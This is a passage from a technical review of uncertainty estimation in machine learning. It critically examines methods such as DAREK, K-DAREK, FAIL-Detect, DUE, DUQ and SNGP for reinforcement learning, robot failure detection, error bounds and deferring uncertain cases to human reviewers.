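In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q. Two were single-pass methods: deep kernel learning with one GP per action, and a version of Posterior Networks. The others were MC dropout with 80 passes and an ensemble of 80 networks. The simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

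With ordinary exploration, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, all four methods learned about equally fast, though the ensemble did not reliably keep its reward high on the pole task. An agent can also explore by drawing one plausible Q function at random and following it, which for an ensemble means picking one member. Exploring this way made the ensemble's rewards more stable, and all four methods reached high rewards. So distance awareness brought no clear advantage in exploration.

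The single-pass methods detected OOD states much better than the ensemble and dropout, which did poorly. But the OOD states were pure noise, with every number drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the pole task, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and about 79% of the noise states lean farther than that. A rule that checked only the pole's angle would have an AUROC of about 0.90. The test therefore reveals a weakness in the ensemble, but it doesn't show that the single-pass methods can detect anything subtle.

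Charpentier and colleagues also disturbed the simulations with increasing strength. When they randomly rescaled the state readings, the single-pass methods consistently became more uncertain as the disturbance grew. Disturbed actions were the hardest case for every method. If a motor pushes harder than it used to, the state can look familiar even though the action now has a different effect. A score based on the state can't detect the change until the agent reaches an unusual state.

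They also prove that deep kernel learning's variance approaches its maximum as one scales up almost any input without limit. The two-feature network shows that this guarantee is weak. Its only feature, x₁, grows without limit in almost every direction, so the result holds. But the input (1, 1000) still has a feature of 1, which is within the range of the training data, and one has to scale the input up by ten, to (10, 10,000), before the feature leaves that range.

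### Penalizing unfamiliar actions in offline learning

In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new, which makes the maximum in the training target dangerous. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.5, and it becomes part of the target for the previous state. If this happens at every state and γ is 0.99, the errors can build up to about 150.

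One remedy is to subtract a penalty, λu(s, a), from each action's estimate, where u is the uncertainty about the action and λ sets the penalty's strength. With a distance-aware u, actions far from the dataset get the largest penalties. If the ten actions each have u = 1 and λ is 2, the highest estimate falls from 1.5 to −0.5. But feature collapse can remove the penalty. If the features ignore grip force, an action with ten times the usual force has features close to those of actions in the dataset, so u stays near zero.

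Much of offline RL estimates uncertainty from disagreement between networks instead of distance from the dataset. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) presents a method meant to get good results with fewer networks. It compares this method with MOPO and COMBO, which use ensembles to model the environment, and with several uncertainty-based methods, including SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL. None of these baselines uses distance from the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single distance-aware network could replace the ensemble.

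### Detecting when a robot is about to fail

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots that learn by imitation, which needs only successful runs for training. Examples of failure are hard to collect because there are so many kinds. For example, when one robot policy tried to put a square on a peg, the square slipped out early or late, landed at one of several wrong angles, or never left the table.

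The main score uses a normalizing flow to turn an observation, made up of image features and the robot's own position readings, into a vector Z that looks like standard normal noise when the observation is familiar. The score is the squared length of Z. If Z has 50 numbers, a familiar observation scores about 50, and one whose Z values are all twice the usual size scores about 200. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold based on successful runs.

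Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found this one the most effective overall. FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than STAC, an earlier method that samples a batch of possible actions and checks whether they stay consistent over time. None of the nine scores came from an ensemble, so the comparison doesn't show whether feature density can match an ensemble.

The robot experiments also show that a novel input does not always lead to failure. One robot had learned to clean up spills with white and gray towels, and the researchers gave it a green one. The robot could still succeed, but a score based only on the observation may flag the green towel anyway.

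FAIL-Detect could also make the reverse error. It uses only the two most recent observations, so a robot that keeps repeating a useless movement might look normal at every moment. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) instead scores a window of recent observations and actions, which could reveal the lack of progress if the window is long enough.

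### Error bounds from spline networks

A controller often needs a bound on its model's error in physical units, which an AUROC doesn't provide. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) presents DAREK, a method that calculates such a bound. It uses a network whose connections are splines, curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. DAREK places the knots at selected training inputs.

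In the simplest case, the pieces are straight lines that pass through the true values at the knots. If the true function's second derivative never exceeds L in size, then between knots τ₁ and τ₂

error ≤ (L/2) · |x − τ₁| · |x − τ₂|

With L = 1 and knots at 0 and 2, the bound is zero at the knots and 0.5 halfway between them. The function x²/2 reaches this bound exactly. The experiments mostly use cubic pieces, for which the bound needs four knots and a limit on the fourth derivative. Since a trained network doesn't fit the knots perfectly, DAREK adds an estimate based on the known errors at the knots.

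With several layers, each layer can magnify the previous layer's errors. If an inner layer's error is at most 0.2, and the outer layer triples distances and adds an error of 0.1, the total is at most 0.7. The true function has no layers, so its smoothness limit and the errors at the knots have to be divided among the network's layers. One way is to assign all the knot error to the last layer. This assumes there is no harmful feature collapse, meaning that the earlier layers never merge two inputs with different true outputs.

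The guarantee also depends on knowing how smooth the true function is. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, tested what happens when this is wrong. Their newer method, K-DAREK, replaces most of the spline layers with small spectrally normalized networks, one for each input number. They fitted it to noisy samples of 10 cos(x) and then lowered the assumed limit on steepness:

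| Assumed limit, compared with the estimate | Average error bound | True values outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | ±2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | ±0.52 | 44.5% |

The curve itself only ranges from −10 to 10, so the most reliable bound is too wide to be of much use.

In practice the limit comes from the training data, which can't show how steep the function is where there are no data. Ataei and colleagues tested K-DAREK on functions with a bump in the middle of a gap in the data, and the true values always stayed inside its bounds. But the bump was broad, and its sides were nearly as steep outside the gap as inside. A tall, narrow spike in the gap would have gone outside the bounds.

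They also compared K-DAREK with other methods on six regression datasets, covering subjects such as concrete strength and house prices. The other methods' intervals extend three standard deviations on each side. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | True values outside the interval | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| K-DAREK, two layers | 0–0.8% | 0.27–0.91 |
| Exact GP | 0.1–1.7% | 0.25–0.83 |
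| Ensemble of five spline networks | 4–21% | 0.34–2.20 |
| DUE | 24–52% | 0.24–0.82 |
| SNGP | 1–65% | 0.96–1.00 |

K-DAREK had better coverage than the ensemble on every dataset and smaller prediction errors on five of the six. The comparison with SNGP isn't informative because SNGP had learned almost nothing. DUE's predictions were at least as accurate as K-DAREK's on every dataset, so its problem was that its intervals were too narrow. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that a low violation rate is easy to get with very wide bounds.

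### Sampled distance-awareness

To compare distance awareness across methods, Ataei and colleagues use a measure called sampled distance-awareness (SDA). For each test input x, they find the nearest reference point τ*, such as a knot, and check whether uncertainty rises as x moves directly away from it:

∇u(x) · (x − τ*) ≥ 0

SDA is the share of test inputs that pass. Using the distance to the nearest point avoids the problems that gaps in the data cause for average distance.

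Suppose the nearest knot is (0, 0) and the test input is (3, 0). If the gradient of the uncertainty is (0.2, −5), the dot product is 0.6 and the input passes. It would also pass if the gradient's first component were a million times smaller, because SDA ignores how much the uncertainty rises. Even a method that gives every input the same uncertainty has a perfect SDA, since its gradient is zero and so is the dot product.

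That flaw may affect the published results. In one experiment, the task was to draw a box around the face in a photograph, using 100 numbers derived from a ResNet-18's features:

| Method | Prediction error | SDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five spline networks | 0.069 | 0.55 |
| DUE | 0.072 | 1.00 |
| DAREK, two layers | 0.073 | 0.88 |
| K-DAREK, two layers | 0.089 | 0.86 |
| GP with inducing points | 0.137 | 1.00 |
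| SNGP | 0.204 | 0.50 |

The ensemble was the most accurate, but its SDA was close to the 0.50 expected by chance. DUE was almost as accurate and had a perfect SDA. The GP with inducing points also had a perfect SDA, but its prediction error stayed at 0.137 for every number of inputs from 5 to 200. This suggests it predicted nearly the same box for every photograph, and its uncertainty may have been nearly constant too.

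### Knots where there are no data

DAREK's first layer treats each input number separately, so its interpolation bound can be zero at points where there are no data, as *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) describes. For example, if the knots are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound is zero whenever x₁ is −1 or 1 and x₂ is 0 or 2, which includes the fictitious knots (−1, 2) and (1, 0). With 5 knots in two dimensions, 20 of the 25 zero points are fictitious, and with more dimensions almost all of them are.

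Their correction, called drainage, replaces the bound with the larger of the original bound and a ramp that rises with distance from the nearest real knot. Very close to a real knot, the original bound stays. For a one-layer DAREK network, drainage raised SDA from 84% to 99.5% in a two-dimensional test and from 96.3% to 99.9% on the face task with 100 inputs. The ensembles stayed near 50% in both.

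Ataei and colleagues present this as a loss of distance awareness, but the error guarantee can fail as well. Suppose the network outputs 0 everywhere and the true function is x₁ − x₂ + 1. The network is right at both real knots, so the bound at (1, 0) is zero, but the error there is 2. Drainage with the slope from their two-dimensional test would raise the bound only to 0.03. They acknowledge that the ramp isn't itself an error bound.

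### Steering around other cars

Ataei and colleagues also tested K-DAREK in a control task. A simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting other cars, and it had no information about their plans. A planner computed a direct route that ignored the other cars, and a safety filter then chose the control input closest to the planned one that would avoid a collision. DAREK or K-DAREK provided the filter with a limit on how far the car's real motion could differ from the model's prediction.

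Ataei and colleagues ran 50 trials at each of 27 combinations of noise in position, velocity and acceleration. With the least acceleration noise, the collision rate was 1.8% for DAREK and 1.1% for K-DAREK. That is about 8 and 5 collisions in 450 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. K-DAREK's collision rate was also lower at the two higher levels of acceleration noise, by 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points. K-DAREK got stuck slightly more often, in 3.3% to 3.5% of trials compared with 2.8% to 3.1% for DAREK, although Ataei and colleagues write that it got stuck less.

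The experiment had no ensemble, so it can't show whether steering with a distance-aware bound is safer than steering with the disagreement between networks. The earlier DAREK paper compared its controller with one based on a GP, again without an ensemble. The smoothness limit for K-DAREK came from the simulator's equations and the known level of acceleration noise, which an engineer working with a real car wouldn't have.

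Speed matters too, since a controller has to recompute its bound at every step. Ataei and colleagues describe K-DAREK as about four times faster than an ensemble. But when they gave each method about 200 trainable parameters, K-DAREK took 220 milliseconds to process the test set, compared with 68 for an ensemble of three and 11 for SNGP. Running the spline calculations in parallel reduced K-DAREK's time to 23 milliseconds.

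## Is a single-pass score good enough to decide when to defer?

Deferral means handing a decision to a human or a fallback system when the uncertainty score passes a threshold. This requires more than a score that ranks inputs well. Someone has to set the threshold before the inputs arrive, and it must miss few of the rare dangerous inputs without raising more false alarms than the reviewers can handle.

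Suppose a clinic's classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are novel, and its uncertainty score flags 90% of the novel images and 5% of the familiar ones. The classifier defers 585 images to a human, of which 90 are novel and 495 are false alarms, and labels the other 10 novel images itself. If only 0.1% of the images were novel, the human would receive about 509 images, of which 9 would be novel.

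If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this score has an AUROC of 0.98, about as high as the best results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But if the reviewers have time for only 100 images, the clinic has to raise the threshold. It would then catch about 61 of the novel images and miss about 39, even though the AUROC is unchanged.

### Experiments that measure deferral directly

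Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) tested DUE on predicting how much a treatment would help an individual, using about 750 examples from the Infant Health and Development Program. Such a prediction requires data on similar people who received the treatment and similar people who didn't. Where either is missing, an expert should decide. DUE predicted the outcomes with and without treatment jointly and used the variance of their difference as the uncertainty score.

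The table gives the prediction error on the cases that remained after deferral. The comparison networks are TARNets, a common design for estimating treatment effects.

| Method | Random 10% deferred | Most uncertain 10% deferred | Shifted data, random 50% | Shifted data, most uncertain 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
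| One network with MC dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

On the original data, deferring by uncertainty cut DUE's error by 47% and the ensemble's by 33%. The tenth of cases that each method deferred accounted for roughly 75% of DUE's total squared error and 60% of the ensemble's. On the shifted data, deferral cut DUE's error by 36% and the ensemble's by 32%. Most of DUE's lead there comes from better predictions, since its error is already lower when cases are deferred at random.

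Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) tested deferral with DUQ on a mixture of familiar and novel images. They rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on a novel image as wrong. With clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the novel ones, DUQ beat the ensemble, even though the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% vs. 92.4% for DUQ). With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two performed about equally.

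However, half of the images in the first mixture and 72% of those in the second were novel. If 72% of the clinic's images were novel, 98% of the images it flagged would be too. These curves therefore barely test the effect of false alarms.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied a task in which the important cases are rare. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions, then applied it to comments on news sites. The system sent a fixed share of comments, from 0.1% to 20%, to a simulated moderator who always labeled them correctly. The overall accuracy is then

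accuracy with review = accuracy alone + α × review efficiency

where α is the share of comments reviewed and review efficiency is the share of those that the model would have got wrong. If the model alone is 96% accurate and 30% of the reviewed comments would have been mistakes, reviewing 5% of comments raises accuracy to 97.5%.

Ensembles gave the best combined results, but the methods differed little. On the news sites, after ordinary training, one SNGP model was slightly better than an ensemble of ten BERT models at separating its own mistakes from its correct predictions (AUROC of 0.946 vs. 0.942), but slightly worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones (0.770 vs. 0.785).

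The choice of which comments to review mattered more than the choice of model. Reviewing the comments whose toxicity probability was closest to 50% gave better combined results than reviewing those with the highest probability. But on the news sites, once moderators reviewed about 2% of comments, reviewing those with the highest probability caught more mistakes per comment reviewed. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the lower share of toxic comments on those sites, 2.5% compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia.

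The lower share of toxic comments also made accuracy misleading. Plain BERT's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia to 96.3% on the news sites, while its AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.973 to 0.780. A program that labeled every comment harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time on the news sites.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and deferral can change which mistakes they make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of a diagnostic model's predictions or only those it didn't defer. Deferral reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, but it increased false negatives. In the clinic example, the human may therefore still misdiagnose some of the 90 novel images they receive.

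### Referring medical images to a doctor

In these tests, one network did about as well as several. Results on medical images are less encouraging for both single networks and ensembles. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores, including DUQ and ensembles of three networks, on six image collections. Each score was used to find the model's mistakes on the kinds of image it was trained on, so that a doctor could review them.

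No method consistently beat the plain softmax probability. DUQ was hard to train on two collections, and on breast ultrasound it classified 56% of images correctly, compared with 74% for the softmax network. Even with a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions, the scores missed many mistakes on most collections.

Disagreement isn't always the best score to take from an ensemble. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) chose mutual information in advance as the main score for an ensemble of five networks, but the variance of their predictions and the highest softmax probability both ranked mistakes better than mutual information did.

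*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found a similar result on ImageNet. When the models rejected the images they were most uncertain about, almost every method performed about as well as an ordinary network. Posterior Networks and a related method were better at ranking their mistakes as more uncertain than their correct predictions, but they also made more mistakes, which cancelled out the gain.

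In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) tested an SNGP-style output layer for detecting retinal damage caused by diabetes. The features came from RETFound, a frozen pretrained retinal model. On 366 images from the collection used for training, the model missed 3 of the 154 that needed referral. Deferring the 73 images with the highest entropy left no misses among the rest.

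Lowering the decision threshold also removed every miss, but it produced 67 false positives, compared with 14 after deferral. That comparison leaves out the work of reviewing the deferred images. If every positive result also goes to a specialist, deferral sends 216 of the 366 images for review (143 positives and 73 deferred), and the lower threshold sends 221. Deferral may still save effort if a quick second look takes less work than a full referral.

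The absence of misses is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model caught all 129 images needing referral that it kept rather than deferred, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Mardhani also seems to have used the same 366 images to choose between versions of the model.

Mardhani then applied the model, without retraining, to 1,878 images from a second collection. It missed 616 of the 844 that needed referral. Deferring the 20% of images with the highest entropy removed 97 of those misses, leaving 519. Deferring a random 20% would be expected to remove 123, and deferring by variance removed 138. A model with a different Bayesian output layer, trained on the second collection, had 129 misses before deferral and 72 after. The experiment included no ensemble, so we can't tell from it whether several networks would have handled the change of collection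 better.

A change in the data doesn't always cause mistakes. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) trained models on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. The models performed better on the severe cases, so a detector that flagged all of them as novel would have deferred many correct diagnoses.

### Setting a threshold without the novel inputs

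Mardhani deferred the most uncertain 20% of each collection. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same procedure, referring a chosen share of the evaluation images to an expert. This procedure tests how well the scores rank images within a collection, but not how well a threshold fixed in advance would work. If nearly every image in Mardhani's second collection scored above a threshold set on the first, it would have deferred nearly all of them, which is safe but not very useful.

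Deferring a fixed share of inputs also limits how many novel ones the human can see. If 30% of the clinic's 10,000 images were novel, a 5% quota would leave at least 2,500 of them to the model.

The clinic can set a fixed threshold using only familiar data, by scoring a held-out set of familiar images and choosing the score that 5% of them exceed. With 1,000 held-out images, the real false-alarm rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, as long as the familiar images don't change.

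This controls false alarms but not misses. To show with 95% confidence that the score misses fewer than 5% of novel images, the clinic would need at least 59 novel examples, and the score would have to flag all of them (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If 1% of images are novel, the clinic would have to label about 5,900 images to find 59. The result would apply only to the kinds of novelty among those 59.

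*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used this kind of calculation to look for a threshold on CIFAR-10 that would guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images. The guarantee had to cover 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once, so even a rule with no observed mistakes needed at least 171 accepted images. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on distance from the class centroid met the target.

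The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same population as the calibration images. Standard conformal prediction, which also calibrates on held-out data, makes a similar assumption. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses SNGP within a conformal framework to classify tissue slides, but SNGP doesn't remove that assumption.

Choosing a method's settings raises the same problem. A hospital, for example, can't tune them on scans of a disease that nobody has seen yet. When van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on telling clothing images from digits, they tuned its gradient penalty on a third collection, printed letters, and the setting that worked best on the letters also worked best on the digits. But they prefer the method they used for CIFAR-10, tuning on the model's own mistakes, because suitable OOD examples are hard to find.

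*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* illustrates the risk of tuning on one kind of novelty. Mahalanobis distance was the best method for detecting damaged photographs at the severity level used to tune it, but it lost its advantage at the next higher level.

A test can also be too easy if batch normalization uses statistics from the test batch, because a batch made up entirely of novel images then stands out as a group. In deployment, novel images usually arrive among familiar ones, so van Amersfoort and colleagues used training statistics instead.

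### How shift moves the threshold

Suppose the clinic buys a new camera that raises every uncertainty score by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, and the human receives about 1,250 familiar images instead of 495. Lowering every score by the same amount again leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the number of missed novel images rises from 10 to 22.

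*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found that on ImageNet, most scores ranked mistakes almost as well on badly damaged photographs as on clean ones, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the rankings got worse as accuracy fell. Even if the ranking stays stable, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold may change. The clinic can track the share of images above the threshold without labels, but a person has to find out whether a rise comes from the camera or from a new disease.

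Rescaling the logits can also change how inputs are ranked. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) identifies this problem in several softmax-based scores. For example, logits of (1, 0, −10) give a highest probability of 73%, and logits of (1.5, 0, 0) give 69%. Multiplying all the logits by five raises these probabilities to 99.3% and 99.9%, which reverses their order. The paper proposes scores based on the gaps between raw logits. In this example, the gaps between the top two logits are 1 and 1.5, and multiplying both by five keeps them in the same order.

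### What each approach misses

Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP as matching the calibration and OOD detection of a deep ensemble with about as much compute as one forward pass. But two methods with the same average performance can fail on different inputs.

In the two-feature problem, suppose training leaves a tiny weight on x₂. One network has the feature x₁ + 0.001x₂, another has x₁ − 0.001x₂, and each doubles its feature to get the logit for the positive class. For the novel input (1, 1000), the features are 2 and 0. Both values are ordinary in the training data, so a density score or a GP on either network's feature gives little or no warning. But the networks' probabilities for the positive class are 98% and 50%, and this disagreement reveals the problem.

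If weight decay had removed both tiny weights, each network would give 88%, so the ensemble would give no warning either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained their ensemble on the interlocking crescents without weight decay to encourage variety. Its members still generalized in nearly the same way, each dividing the classes with a diagonal line. The researchers suspect that more complex data let networks differ more, which may be why ensembles did better on CIFAR-10.

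An ensemble can therefore catch some inputs that have collapsed in every member, as long as the collapse differs between members. In the two-ovals problem, though, SNGP was uncertain about inputs on which the ensemble was confident. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) warn that DUE's uncertainty isn't guaranteed to be correct, and that a wrong estimate could lead to automating a decision that an expert should have made.

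### Combining distance with confidence

Most of a deployed model's mistakes may be on familiar inputs. Suppose the clinic's classifier is wrong on 5% of its familiar images, which is 495 mistakes. A distance score that doesn't depend on the prediction would flag about 25 of them by chance and miss the other 470, while missing only 10 novel images.

The clinic could also defer the 5% of familiar images with the highest softmax entropy. If those contain half the mistakes and the two scores are independent, the number of mistakes that get through falls from 470 to about 235. The human would then review at least 1,055 images instead of 585.

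*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* recommends such a pair, Mahalanobis distance and softmax entropy. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was 0.15, so they carry mostly different information. A single score that combines them may still be no better than either one alone.

In Gogulapati's experiment, entropy detected mistakes best, with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for a logistic regression that combined entropy, distance and the highest probability. With thresholds certified on 1,000 calibration images, entropy deferred 1,518 of the 10,000 test images and caught about 534 of the 708 mistakes. The logistic regression deferred 1,939 images and caught about 530 mistakes.

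The regression was fitted to data with only 76 mistakes, and the experiment used one network and a very simple distance. It also included no novel images, which are what the distance score is best at detecting. The result is good evidence against adding distance to detect ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show how the combination would perform in the clinic.

Other methods are meant to handle both inputs the classifier gets wrong and novel inputs. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) combines softmax confidence with a score from the features and sets the parameters using familiar data. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) trains a small network to decide which inputs to accept, using signals including the classifier's confidence, the distance to the nearest training examples and an estimate of density. A trained combination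 like this can give distance too little weight if few of its training examples are novel.

Using a separate threshold for each score, as in DDU, avoids having to learn weights. The clinic can allow 5% false alarms each for distance and entropy. An unreliable distance score then wastes some of the reviewers' time, but it can't cancel a warning from the entropy score, as it can in a weighted sum. Reviewers can also see why an image was flagged, so they can send unfamiliar images to a specialist and ask for a second opinion on ambiguous ones.
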